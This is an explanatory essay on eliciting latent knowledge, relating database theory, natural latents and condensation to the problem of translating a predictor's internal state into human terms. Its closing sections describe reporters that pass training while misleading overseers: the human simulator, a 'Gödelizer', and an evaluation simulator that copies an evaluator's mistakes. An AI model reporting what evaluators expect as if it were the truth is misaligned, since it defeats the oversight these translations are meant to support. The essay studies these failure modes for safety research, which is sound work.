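None of these papers deals with learned world models, and many human concepts lack the large range of values that the 0–1 law requires. A door is open or closed, and a probe often outputs only yes or no, so better training or a larger network would not add more values.

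Suppose the human vocabulary records whether a stone is genuine or a replica, and the mapping produces `Kind(b1, ⊥3)`. Naive evaluation treats ⊥3 as a new constant, different from both "genuine" and "replica". This leads to three answers:

| Question | Naive answer | Correct status |
|---|---|---|
| Is b1 something other than a replica? | Yes | Open |
| Is b1 something other than genuine? | Yes | Open |
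| Is b1 genuine or a replica? | No | Certainly yes |

The first two answers cannot both be right, and each is right with probability 1/2 if the two values are equally likely. The third answer is wrong even though the question is a positive query. Naive evaluation finds every certain answer to such a query when a null can stand for a new constant, but here a null cannot.

The errors also accumulate. For ten such stones, naive evaluation returns the answer that none is a replica, which has a probability of 1/1,024 if the values are equally likely and independent. The unknown takers cause a similar problem if only five people could have entered the vault, because "The guard took nothing" then has a probability of (4/5)², or 0.64.

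The assumption that the unknowns are independent is also doubtful. Two thefts on the same night may well have the same thief, and a box of stones from one dealer may be all genuine or all replicas. Liu and colleagues leave dependencies between unknowns to future work. The predictor may also have evidence about an unknown that the mapping doesn't carry over. If that evidence makes it nearly certain that the guard is the thief, a calculation that gives everyone an equal chance is a poor guide to what the machine state represents.

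Limiting the values also makes exact answers harder to find. In their work on uncertainty-annotated databases, Feng and colleagues note that when an entry can be one of several listed alternatives, finding certain answers is coNP-complete even for conjunctive queries, which are easy with unrestricted nulls.

Q⁺ and Q? remain safe, because their guarantees hold for every valuation, including those that use only the listed values. They may leave more questions open than necessary, though. For "Is b1 genuine or a replica?", Q⁺ finds no certain "yes", because it doesn't know that the list is complete. A conditional table can use the list. The condition for "yes" is

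⊥3 = genuine or ⊥3 = replica,

and once someone tells the solver that these are the only two values, it can prove that the condition always holds. For a concept with few values, it therefore makes sense to run Q⁺ and Q? first and give the solver only the questions they leave open, together with the list of allowed values. The list is itself a claim about the human vocabulary, and it can be wrong. If b1 is a genuine diamond with a replica glued to its base, neither value is right, but the solver will still report that one of them must be.

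## What a translation loses in each direction

The methods described so far start from whatever facts the mapping produces, but information can be lost before that point, in either direction. Two situations that people describe differently may produce the same machine state, so no reader of that state can tell them apart. Or people may use a single word for things that the machine state represents separately, so a true answer can leave out an important change.

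### Questions that the machine state settles

In database research, a view is the stored answer to a query about a database that nobody can access directly. A set of views V determines a question Q if

V(D) = V(D′) implies Q(D) = Q(D′), for all databases D and D′.

*Datalog Rewritings of Regular Path Queries using Views* (2015) points out that if databases that look the same through the views V always give the same answer to a query Q, then there is a function f such that Q(D) = f(V(D)) for every database D.

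Suppose one view lists the objects that somebody took, and another lists the people who took something. If the first lists b2 and b4 and the second lists p1 and p2, p1 may have taken b2 and p2 may have taken b4, or the other way round. Both possibilities produce the same lists, so the views determine whether there was a theft but not who took what.

The definition of determinacy applies easily to neural networks, though the papers on determinacy do not discuss them. The hidden database is the world, and the view is the network's activations. In the notation of Li and colleagues, if two states of the world w and w′ have f1(α(w)) = f1(α(w′)), every reader g returns the same answer for both. Suppose a thief replaced the diamond with a perfect copy before the camera started recording. The predictor gets the same input as it would if the diamond were still there, so its activations are the same,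 and any reporter that answers "yes" or "no" is wrong in one of the two cases. Making the reporter more complicated would not fix this, but adding another sensor might.

One pair of situations with the same activations but different answers is enough to show that the activations do not determine the answer. It is much harder to show that they do. In a test set of a few thousand situations, probably no two produce exactly the same activations, so on that set the activations determine the answer to every question, even one about the weather in another city. The function f from activations to answers may therefore be a lookup table that is useless in new situations. The next section describes a probabilistic condition under which one agent's concept must be a function of another's.

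### Settled answers that are hard to extract

A rewriting of Q is a query R over the views such that R(V(D)) = Q(D) for every D. Determinacy guarantees that the function f exists, but not that a given query language can express it.

Suppose `Passed(p, q)` means that p handed a bag to q, and nobody can see these facts. One view, P3, lists every pair of people linked by a chain of three handovers, and another, P4, lists every pair linked by a chain of four. Together they determine P5, the pairs linked by a chain of five:

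P5(x, y) ⇔ ∃z (P4(x, z) ∧ ∀v (P3(v, z) → P4(v, y)))

If a chain of five handovers leads from x to y, let z be the last person before y. Then four handovers lead from x to z, and anyone who can reach z in three handovers can reach y in four. Conversely, suppose some z meets this condition, and let v be the first person after x on a chain of four handovers from x to z. Three handovers lead from v to z, so by the condition four lead from v to y. Adding the handover from x to v gives a chain of five from x to y.

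No conjunctive query over P3 and P4 can compute P5, because adding pairs to the two views never removes an answer to such a query but can remove a pair from P5. Suppose that in one world a bag goes from a to b, c, d, e and then f. P3 contains (a, d), (b, e) and (c, f), P4 contains (a, e) and (b, f), and P5 contains (a, f). In a second world, each of the five pairs in P3 and P4 has its own separate chain through other people. P3 and P4 still contain all five pairs, plus some others, but no chain has five handovers, so P5 is empty.

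One-way rules like those in the vault would lose this answer. They allow extra facts, so the second world is a solution for the first world's views, and it is therefore not certain that five handovers lead from a to f.

Researchers took a long time to separate determinacy from rewriting. According to *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (Gogacz and Marcinkowski, 2015), an algorithm from 1995 can decide whether a conjunctive query has a conjunctive rewriting over conjunctive views. In 2005 Segoufin and Vianu published a proof that such a rewriting exists whenever the views determine the query. Two years later, they and Nash reported that the proof was wrong and gave a counterexample. They also proved that no algorithm can decide determinacy for unions of conjunctive queries. For these queries, according to *Some Model Theory of Guarded Negation* (2020), determinacy over finite databases does not even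 guarantee a rewriting in first-order logic.

### What undecidability leaves possible

Gogacz and Marcinkowski proved that determinacy is undecidable for conjunctive queries too. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every set of conjunctive views and every conjunctive query, whether the views determine the query. Their proof allows infinite databases, but *Some Model Theory of Guarded Negation* reports that the result also holds for finite ones.

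The chase can confirm that the views determine the query, but it can't always show that they don't. It uses a green and a red copy of the hidden database that look the same through the views. Each view therefore gives two rules, that whatever it lists in green it also lists in red, and the reverse. The chase starts with green facts that make the query true for some new constants, then adds the facts these rules require. If infinite databases are allowed, the views determine the query exactly when the red version of the query eventually becomes true for the same constants.

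For the two views about thefts and the query "Who took what?", the chase starts with a green `Took(a, b)`. Somebody must have taken b in red, and a must have taken something in red, so the chase adds the red facts `Took(⊥1, b)` and `Took(a, ⊥2)`. Since ⊥2 was taken in red, somebody must also have taken it in green, and that person must have taken something in red, and so on. The chase never stops and never produces a red `Took(a, b)`. In this case the swapped thefts already show that the answer is "no", but no general method can recognise every case in which the chase will run forever without success.

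Many narrower versions of the problem are still decidable despite the theorem. Gogacz and Marcinkowski list several, including the case where each view returns a single column, as the two views about thefts do. They also note that the problem becomes decidable once the contents of the views are known. For example, if the views show that b2 is the only missing object and p1 the only thief, then p1 took b2, even though the views do not determine who took what in general. A person questioning a reporter usually has one particular machine state in mind, so this easier problem is often the one that matters.

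A stricter condition, monotonic determinacy, requires that adding facts to the views never removes an answer. *On monotonic determinacy and rewritability for recursive queries and views* (2020) shows that this condition is decidable for conjunctive queries, even when the views are recursive, although the algorithm may take doubly exponential time. *Synthesizing nested relational queries from implicit specifications* (2022) gives a method for turning a proof of determinacy into an explicit rewriting, in a query language for nested tables.

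### One word for two minerals

Losses in the other direction are easier to overlook because the answers stay true. One example from the discussion of ELK is set in 1763, a century before anyone discovered that the word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A vault holds a lump of jadeite, and its owners need jadeite specifically, although they do not know this. One plan would use a chemical process to turn the lump into nephrite. The predictor represents the two minerals separately and predicts the change. The owners ask whether the jade will still be in the vault, and the reporter correctly answers "yes".

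As a mapping, the word "jade" needs two rules:

```
Jadeite(x)   →  Jade(x)
Nephrite(x)  →  Jade(x)
```

The machine state contains `Jadeite(j)` before the change and `Nephrite(j)` after it. The chase produces `Jade(j)` both times, and the two machine states have the same solutions, so every question in the human vocabulary gets the same certain answers before and after. The reporter's "yes" follows from the mapping, the mapping is right about what people mean by "jade", and the machine state is accurate. The owners would want to ask about the change, but they have no word that distinguishes jadeite from nephrite.

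### Translating back

One can find out what a mapping loses by trying to reverse it. Let M be the mapping from the machine's vocabulary to the human one, and M′ a mapping in the other direction. The round trip M ∘ M′ links a set of machine facts I1 to a set I2 if there is a set of facts J in the human vocabulary such that J is a solution for I1 under M and I2 is a solution for J under M′.

*Inverting Schema Mappings* (Fagin, 2006) gave the first formal definition of an inverse. A mapping M′ is an inverse of M if applying M and then M′ links database I1 to database I2 exactly when I1 ⊆ I2. The definition uses ⊆ rather than = because one-way rules always allow extra facts.

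The jade mapping has no inverse. If M′ were an inverse, the round trip would link {Nephrite(j)} to itself through some solution J. J must contain `Jade(j)`, so it is also a solution for {Jadeite(j)}. The round trip would therefore also link {Jadeite(j)} to {Nephrite(j)}, which an inverse does not allow because {Jadeite(j)} is not a subset of {Nephrite(j)}.

Few mappings have an inverse. The vault mapping has none, because it ignores the position of every object outside region 9. Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2007), in *Quasi-inverses of schema mappings*, therefore relaxed the definition. They treat two sets of machine facts as equivalent if they have the same solutions, and a quasi-inverse only has to meet Fagin's condition up to this equivalence. Since {Jadeite(j)} and {Nephrite(j)} are equivalent, the rule

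```
Jade(x)  →  Jadeite(x)
```

is a quasi-inverse of the jade mapping, even though it turns nephrite into jadeite. The rule `Jade(x) → Nephrite(x)` is an equally good one. If a reporter used either rule to say which mineral was in the vault, the answer would be a mapping artefact.

Arenas, Pérez and Riveros (2009), in *The Recovery of a Schema Mapping*, require instead that the reverse mapping never exclude the truth. M′ is a recovery of M if the round trip links every I that has a solution to itself. The rule `Jade(x) → Jadeite(x)` fails this test, because it excludes a machine state that contains only `Nephrite(j)`. A reverse mapping with no rules passes but recovers nothing. The best choice is a maximum recovery, whose round trip allows only those links that every other recovery also allows. For jade, it is

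```
Jade(x)  →  Jadeite(x) ∨ Nephrite(x)
```

*Composition and Inversion of Schema Mappings* (Arenas, Pérez and colleagues, 2009), a survey by the same group, describes how to compute a maximum recovery from certain answers. The algorithm treats the right side of each rule as a query and works out which machine facts make it certain. Those facts become the right side of the reverse rule. `Jade(x)` is certain exactly when the machine state contains `Jadeite(x)` or `Nephrite(x)`, so the right side of the reverse rule is that disjunction. The algorithm also adds the condition that x is a constant, not a null.

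Every mapping made of source-to-target rules has a maximum recovery, but some have neither an inverse nor a quasi-inverse. An example from the survey, restated for the bag, is

```
Passed(x, z) ∧ Passed(z, y)  →  Linked(x, y) ∧ Courier(z)
```

The maximum recovery has two rules. If x and y are linked, x passed the bag to someone who passed it to y. If z is a courier, someone passed the bag to z, and z passed it on. We can't tell from either rule which courier linked which pair, because the original mapping loses that information.

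A maximum recovery can show where a translation loses detail. An "or" on the right side of a reverse rule means a human term merges several machine concepts, and a "there is" means the translation dropped a value. If the human vocabulary gained separate words for the two kinds of jade, the "or" would disappear and the mapping would have an inverse. People would still have to learn what the new words meant. A later section covers how a reporter can warn people about a distinction they lack.

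The survey's algorithm takes exponential time, and for some mappings every maximum recovery written as ordinary rules with "or" is exponentially long. If the original rules contain no "there is", quadratic time is enough. The survey also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that works for all source-to-target rules, but its output is in a more expressive language. Using a maximum recovery can also take a lot of computation. Each lump of jade may be either mineral, so a report of ten lumps leaves at least 1,024 possible machine states.

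A round trip has to start on the machine side to expose a bad reverse rule. Under `Jade(x) → Jadeite(x)`, "jade" becomes jadeite and then "jade" again, so a trip that starts with the human word shows no error. A trip that starts with nephrite goes to "jade" and then to jadeite, which is the wrong mineral. The work on inverses does not cover neural networks, but the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also start on the machine side, turning an activation into text and then back into an activation. If the text were only "jade", the second module would lack the information to identify the mineral, and picking the wrong one would increase the reconstruction error if the two minerals' activations differed enough.

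Recoveries are also useful when the machine vocabulary changes. Suppose someone has one mapping from the old machine vocabulary to the human vocabulary and another to the new machine vocabulary. Arenas and colleagues prove that reversing the second mapping with a suitable maximum recovery, and then applying the first, gives the best translation from the new vocabulary, meaning one that allows every solution the old translation allowed and as few others as possible. If the new machine vocabulary had a single term for jadeite and emerald, the result would translate that term as "jade or emerald". With a retrained network, however, nobody is likely to have the mapping from the old vocabulary to the new one.

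### Replacing a question with one that has a complete answer

A translation can also lose individual facts, for example when a probe misses some of the diamonds. The completeness assertions mentioned earlier can help work out which questions this affects. Razniewski (2014) studied them in *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* because schools in the Italian province of Bolzano often submit their data late. In an invented example, an administrator sees a 37 per cent drop in top maths grades at middle schools after a change in teaching methods, then learns that the data has not arrived yet.

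The theory compares an ideal database, which contains every true fact, with the available database, which contains some of them. A query is complete if it has the same answers on both. The statement

Compl(R(s); G)

means that the available database contains every ideal fact that matches R(s) and meets the condition G.

Corman, Nutt and Savković (2024), in *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries*, use a school database with three such statements. It contains all primary schools, all pupils at schools in the district of Merano, and all learners of English who attend a primary school. Someone asks for the pupils at primary schools in Merano who are learning a language. To check whether this query is complete, replace its variables with new constants, which gives three facts:

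```
pupil(n, c, s)    school(s, primary, merano)    learns(n, l)
```

The statements guarantee that the first two facts are available, but not the third, because l need not be English. Without the third fact, the query no longer returns n, so it is incomplete and could miss someone who is learning German.

Corman and colleagues replace such a query with the closest complete query on either side:

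| Query | Complete? |
|---|---|
| More general: pupils at primary schools in Merano | Yes |
| Original: those who are learning a language | No |
| More specific: those who are learning English | Yes |

The general query's results include everyone the original query should return, which helps someone looking for a particular pupil. The specific query gives a correct partial count that the administration can already publish.

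To find the general query, Corman and colleagues first remove redundant conditions from the original, then drop every condition that the statements do not guarantee. They repeat this step until nothing changes, because a dropped condition may have guaranteed another. If any complete generalisation exists, the closest one is unique, apart from equivalent ways of writing it. But a query can have several equally close specialisations, or infinitely many with none closest, so Corman and colleagues limit the size of the queries they search.

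The method was developed for databases but would also suit a reporter. Suppose tests show that the translation records every object in the vault, every cut stone, and every diamond that is a cut stone. "Which diamonds are in the vault?" is not a complete query, because the probe may miss an uncut diamond. "What is in the vault?" and "Which cut diamonds are in the vault?" are both complete. If b1 is the only cut stone, the general question returns b1 and b3 and the specific one returns b1, so the vault contains one or two diamonds, depending on whether b3 is an uncut diamond.

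This reasoning assumes that every available fact is true, so a probe that mistakes glass for diamond would invalidate it. The completeness statements also need separate evidence. Razniewski points out that one can hardly check completeness by looking at the data, because missing facts don't appear in it. For data that a formal process generates, Razniewski checks completeness against the state of the process, such as whether a school has finished its enrolments. A trained probe has no such record, so the evidence has to come from tests on cases where people already know which facts should appear. A single missed diamond among the cut stones would refute the statement.

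Query replacement cannot help the jade's owners, because their question may already be complete and any replacement would still use a vocabulary that does not distinguish the two minerals.

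## When one agent's concept must be a function of another's

Test cases alone cannot show that the answer to a question is a function of a network's activations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead derive the existence of such a function from assumptions about probabilities. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions but may use different concepts. Alice wants a guarantee that her concept is a function of Bob's, whatever concept Bob uses. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, that function correctly maps the machine state to one term in the human vocabulary.

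### Mediation and redundancy

Both agents predict two observables, X1 and X2, which could be the footage from two cameras. Each agent explains them with a latent variable, one that appears in the agent's model but not in the data. Call Alice's latent variable A and Bob's B. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models give the same probabilities P(X1, X2), and that each latent variable mediates between the observables. A variable L mediates if X1 and X2 are independent given L:

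P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) · P(X2 | L)

Someone who knows L therefore learns nothing more about X2 by looking at X1.

A variable is redundant if either observable alone determines its value, so that L = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant, because almost any small patch of the bicycle reveals it. A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant.

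An example from *Elementary condensation* (2026) illustrates the difference. A fair coin picks the topic of a short text, animals or tools. Each word is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Let X1 and X2 be the first two words.

| Variable | Does it mediate? | Is it redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | Yes | Yes |
| The first word | Yes | No, the second word does not reveal it |
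| A constant | No, the words still share a topic | Yes |

### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if B mediates and A is redundant, then A is a function of B. For any fixed value of B, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But both equal A, so they always match, and two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies. Each value of B therefore goes with exactly one value of A.

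Real concepts meet these conditions only roughly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. The entropy H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B. It is zero when A is a function of B. Let e0 be the information that X1 and X2 still share given B, and let e1 = H(A | X1) and e2 = H(A | X2). Then

H(A | B) ≤ e0 + e1 + e2.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of Bayes nets, while *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* (2025) gives a shorter proof based on mutual information, the information that two variables share. In outline, the uncertainty splits into two parts:

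H(A | B) = H(A | B, X1) + I(A; X1 | B)

The first part is at most e1, because knowing B as well as X1 cannot increase the uncertainty about A. The second part is the information X1 gives about A once B is known. Given B, X1 shares only e0 bits with X2, and knowing X2 leaves at most e2 bits of uncertainty about A, so the second part is at most e0 + e2.

### The only concepts with a guarantee

The main theorem states that Alice can guarantee that A is a function of B, for every B that Bob might use, if and only if A is a natural latent.

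The "if" part follows directly, since a natural latent is redundant and B mediates. It also requires the two agents to make the same predictions, so that if f1(X1) = f2(X2) holds with certainty in Alice's model, it also does in Bob's.

For the "only if" part, Alice doesn't know which latent variable Bob uses, so the guarantee has to cover even odd choices. Bob could use X1 itself, which mediates trivially because once it is fixed it cannot vary with X2. The guarantee then requires A to be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so A must be a function of X2 too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition, and A mediates by assumption, so A is a natural latent. An earlier version of the argument, *Minimal motivation of natural latents* (2024), used a weaker form of redundancy and guaranteed only a stochastic function, which gives probabilities for A but not always a definite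 value.

The assumption that Alice's variable mediates rules out trivial concepts such as a constant, which is a function of anything. A person who wants the answer to one question doesn't need this assumption. The answer to "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?" doesn't mediate between two camera feeds, because it doesn't explain why both record the same flicker in the lighting. But if the answer could be determined from either feed alone, it could also be determined from any mediator.

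If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent is a function of the other's, so the two contain the same information. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will often converge on natural latents for this reason, though they offer this only as an intuition.

### Temperature and coin flips

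Temperature is approximately a natural latent over X1 and X2, the exact molecular states of two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Either state gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, knowing one region's state barely helps predict the other's, because the molecules move chaotically. Alice's temperature is a function of Bob's variable whether Bob describes the gas by the average kinetic energy of its molecules or tracks every molecule in one region. If the regions touch, their states may be linked at the boundary, and temperature no longer mediates between them. If one end of the container is hotter, neither region fixes the temperature of the other.

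No finite region fixes the temperature to unlimited precision, so Alice has to round it, and the estimates from two regions may then round to different values. Wentworth and Lorell quantify this kind of error in a second example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, finds the median of the results, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the median shows which side came up more often.

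The two batches are X1 and X2. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias, so e0 = 0. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch. The first batch determines it, so e1 = 0, but the second batch can give the wrong value if the coin is nearly fair. Summing over all 1,001² pairs of head counts gives e2 = 0.058 bits. A rough estimate gives about the same value. A thousand flips measure the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, so about 6 per cent of possible biases are close enough to 1/2 to leave the median in doubt, and each of these leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty.

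Wentworth and Lorell use the larger of the two redundancy errors twice and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two errors separate lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.041 bits on average, but knowing that a coin is perfectly fair leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the median.

### Camera footage as the observables

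The vault example, which Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss, shows how much depends on the choice of observables. Let X1 and X2 be the future footage from two cameras. If either feed alone were enough to tell whether the diamond was on its pedestal, every mediator would determine the answer. The proof suggests a way to extract it: a person could take the value of B, generate the footage that the predictor expects for that value, and look at it. The human simulator does essentially this, and it gives correct answers about redundant concepts because a person can work out the answers from the footage.

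If a thief fakes both feeds, neither feed determines whether the diamond is there, so the concept is no longer redundant. Allowing for small errors does not solve the problem. Suppose the footage is misleading in one case in 1,000. Each feed then leaves at most 0.011 bits of uncertainty on average, and the bound for an exact mediator is 0.023 bits. This bound holds even if B is just the footage from one camera and contains no trace of the theft. A translation can therefore be nearly perfect on average and still fail in the rare cases that people most want to ask about.

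Other observables might work better. If X1 were the weight on the pedestal and X2 a jeweller's inspection of the stone, the presence of the diamond would be much closer to redundant. But the guarantee would apply only if the predictor made the same predictions as a person about weights and inspections, and had a latent variable that explains how they are linked. Training the predictor on footage alone does not ensure either condition.

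### Predictions that nearly agree

People want to question a superhuman predictor because it predicts things they cannot, so they do not share all its predictions. The theorem can still apply to observables on which the two agree, since it allows disagreement about everything else. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which two agents' predictions are close but their concepts are not.

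A channel takes in a message X1 of a million random bits and outputs X2. If the channel works, X2 equals X1. If it is broken, X2 is random and independent of X1. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

The usual measure of the distance between two sets of predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that data from one would provide against the other. Here it is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the million-bit message. But Alice's natural latent is the message itself, while Bob's is empty. Even though each latent meets the conditions in its owner's model to within about a billionth of a bit, Alice's cannot be computed from Bob's.

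A reader replying to the post questions whether this is a defect. The reader argues that a short report of a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists think about the brain, so a small amount of evidence should sometimes change an agent's concepts. This fairly describes how agents learn, but it doesn't help with translation. If only one of a person and a predictor knows the result of such an experiment, they may have no shared concept to translate.

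The post also describes a partial fix, in which each agent builds a latent variable by drawing a new copy of each observable from its distribution given the other observable. Bob's variable is then almost always noise, but has a tiny chance of containing the message. The two variables still differ by about a million bits in the total information they carry about the observables. But given the same value of the variable, the agents' predictions about the observables differ by only about 100 bits on average. A similar bound holds for any two distributions, but it weakens as the number of observables grows.

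### Whether a natural latent exists

An exact natural latent requires some function of X1 to match some function of X2 with certainty, and a little noise is enough to prevent this. Let X1 be a fair random bit and X2 a copy of it that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. All four combinations of values are possible, so the only functions that always match are constants. A constant leaves X1 and X2 sharing 0.92 bits of information, so it does not mediate. X1 itself is a reasonable approximation, because it mediates exactly and X2 leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it.

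*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates the two conditions to older measures of common information. The Gács–Körner measure is the most information that two people, each seeing only one of the observables, could extract and be certain to agree on. For the noisy copy it is 0. The Wyner measure is the least information about the pair that a mediator must contain, here about 0.99 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal. They differ for most distributions, including all non-degenerate Gaussian ones, in which bell-curve noise links the observables and neither is an exact function of the other. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) concludes that the theory has to rely on approximation, which makes the size of the errors decisive in practice.

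The agents must also agree on how to divide the data into observables, because the errors depend on this division. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. A single roll reveals little about the bias, but if X1 is the first 500 rolls and X2 the other 500, both give nearly the same estimate. In the vault, a visitor who stays for ten minutes may appear in the footage from both cameras. Dividing the footage by hour instead would put that visitor in only one part, so the visit would not be redundant.

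### Condensation

Natural latents describe what is common to all the observables, but many concepts concern only some of them. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers these too. *Condensation* (2025), an introduction to the theory, compares concepts to the reference notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better the set of notebooks.

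A clerk recording three words on one topic could keep a separate two-bit notebook for each word. Answering a question about two of the words then requires reading four bits, although the two words contain only three bits of information, because both notebooks record the topic. A better system stores the topic once, tagged with all three words, and one further bit for each word. Answering any question then requires reading exactly as many bits as there are bits of information in the answer, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation.

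Eisenstat proves that two perfect condensations of the same data must largely correspond. For any set of tags, the notebooks that have at least those tags contain the same information in both condensations. An approximate version of the result holds for nearly perfect condensations.

One agent's concept may correspond to a combination of another agent's variables. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a random walk, in which each step goes up or down by chance. One agent records the position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another agent does the same but divides the walk at different times. The two agents' variables don't match individually, but a few variables from one agent determine each variable of the other fairly well. If a network's variables and a person's concepts were related in this way, a probe that looked for a single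 matching variable would miss a concept that could be found by combining several.

Condensation has its own limits. *Condensation* notes that some data has no perfect condensation, or even a nearly perfect one, and that the theory ignores how much computation it takes to get an answer from the notebooks. Eisenstat also avoids calling the theory's starting variables "observables", because dividing experience into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. *Elementary condensation* had this problem when it scored features of the language model GPT-2 small, using positions in the text as the variables. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each token separately, but this may only mean that the passages share nothing at fixed positions. The experiments also did not test Eisenstat's main prediction, that two good sets of concepts will agree.

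### Finding the function

The theorem establishes that a function exists but does not identify it. It also puts no limit on how complicated the function may be, whereas Li and colleagues' definition of a world model requires a simple one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes searching for a small variable that shares as much information as possible with each observable. This is probably easier than optimising for mediation and redundancy directly. *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2023) trains a network on samples of two variables to separate the information they share from the information unique to each. If either method found a shared variable in the vault footage, someone would still have to determine whether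 it tracked the diamond or only the image of one.

A rival approach replaces the two observables with comparisons between groups of data. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that if the groups are diverse enough, the comparisons identify the hidden concepts without assumptions about the kind of concept or how the concepts produce the data. When the groups are not diverse enough for every concept, local comparisons can still identify some of them. For the vault, the groups might be nights with and without a visitor, or with a real diamond and a replica. Someone would have to collect examples of each, including thefts that the cameras did not show.

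## Why correct example answers do not single out one translation

People can try to learn a translation from examples by asking a reporter about situations they understand, marking its answers, and training it until every answer is right. As an earlier section explained, this can produce the human simulator. Many other wrong reporters would also pass this test, including some that do translate the machine state.

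### Three objects and two dictionaries

In logic, an interpretation assigns each name in a language an object in a domain, and each predicate a set of those objects. Here the language is the human vocabulary and the domain is whatever the network represents. Training selects for an interpretation that makes people's answers true. The intended interpretation links "diamond" to the network's representation of diamonds, but others may fit the answers equally well.

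Suppose a machine state represents three objects and two features, u and v:

| Object | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | on | off |
| b2 | on | on |
| b3 | off | on |

Feature u represents being a diamond, and v represents being in a locked case. People have supplied four correct answers:

- b2 is a diamond.
- b2 is in a locked case.
- Some diamond is not in a locked case.
- Something in a locked case is not a diamond.

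Swapping the two meanings makes "diamond" stand for v and "in a locked case" stand for u. All four sentences are still true, because b2 has both features, b3 has only v, and b1 has only u. But nobody has asked whether b1 is a diamond, and the swapped dictionary gives "no" when the right answer is "yes".

Asking about b1 exposes the swap only if the names keep their meanings. Suppose the dictionary also exchanges two names, so that "b1" means b3 and "b3" means b1. Exchanging the table's two columns and also its first and last rows leaves the pattern unchanged, so every sentence in this vocabulary keeps its truth value. No set of correct answers about this machine state could then rule out the wrong dictionary.

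Exact symmetries like this are rare in practice, and a dictionary has to work for many machine states, so more examples will eliminate most accidental matches. But the larger the network is relative to the set of answers, the more likely some scrambled dictionary fits them all. Testing on new sentences doesn't always help. For example, "Some diamond is in a locked case" follows from the first two answers, so every dictionary that fits those answers also passes this test.

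### Interpretations made to order

Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. The standard proof constructs one from the language's own symbols. A reporter could similarly work out what a person would answer, then construct an interpretation of a network's activations that makes this answer true. Some writers on ELK call such a reporter a Gödelizer.

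A Gödelizer gives the same answers as the human simulator, although it technically translates the machine state. It treats the activations as symbols that can stand for anything, and it could construct a new interpretation of them for each question. A penalty on computation might lead it to reuse interpretations, but it would be hard to make it use the same one for every question.

Another wrong reporter reads a real variable of the predictor, but not the intended one. If the predictor represents what the guard will believe, the reporter could link "the diamond is in the vault" to "the guard will believe the diamond is in the vault". The reporter's answers are then correct whenever the guard is right.

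Labelled examples alone do not determine the answer for any unlabelled state. Suppose a yes-or-no question can arise in n distinguishable machine states, and people have labelled m of them. Then 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions from machine states to answers fit all the labels. For any unlabelled state, exactly half of these functions give "yes". If training reliably produces one answer for that state, the cause must be something other than the labels, such as the network's architecture or the training algorithm.

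Correct examples also don't single out one rule for a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs, yet such classifiers often work well on new pictures. Underdetermination alone is therefore no reason to expect a reporter to fail. A reporter is in a worse position because at least one other rule that fits its examples, the human simulator, is also fairly simple, and people cannot label the cases where the human simulator and the intended translation give different answers.

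Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this rival, which they call the evaluation simulator. They define an agent as robustly capable if its behaviour is optimal for its objective under every shift in a given range of conditions. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because it has to reproduce those mistakes to get the highest score.

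The other theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If a training strategy does not favor any robustly capable agent over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. For example, an engineer might label code as correct or faulty without error. A system trained on these labels could learn to detect faults, or to detect what the engineer would call a fault. Its answers would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to see.

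This 2026 result does not establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also does not rule out strategies that choose between equally capable agents by inspecting their internals.

### Right totals from wrong digits

Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules use the term "reasoning shortcut" for a related problem, in which a system gives the right labels using the wrong concepts. In a common test task, a network is given images of two handwritten digits and only their sum as a label. The network has to work out which digit each image shows, and a fixed rule adds the two.

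Suppose the network reads each image separately, always reads a given digit the same way, and can choose any value from 0 to 9. The number of ways to get every training sum right depends on which pairs it sees:

| Training pairs | Readings that get every sum right |
|---|---|
| 0+1, 2+3, 4+5, 6+7 and 8+9 | 1,440 |
| Every even digit with every odd digit | 2 |
| The same, plus 0+0 | 1 |

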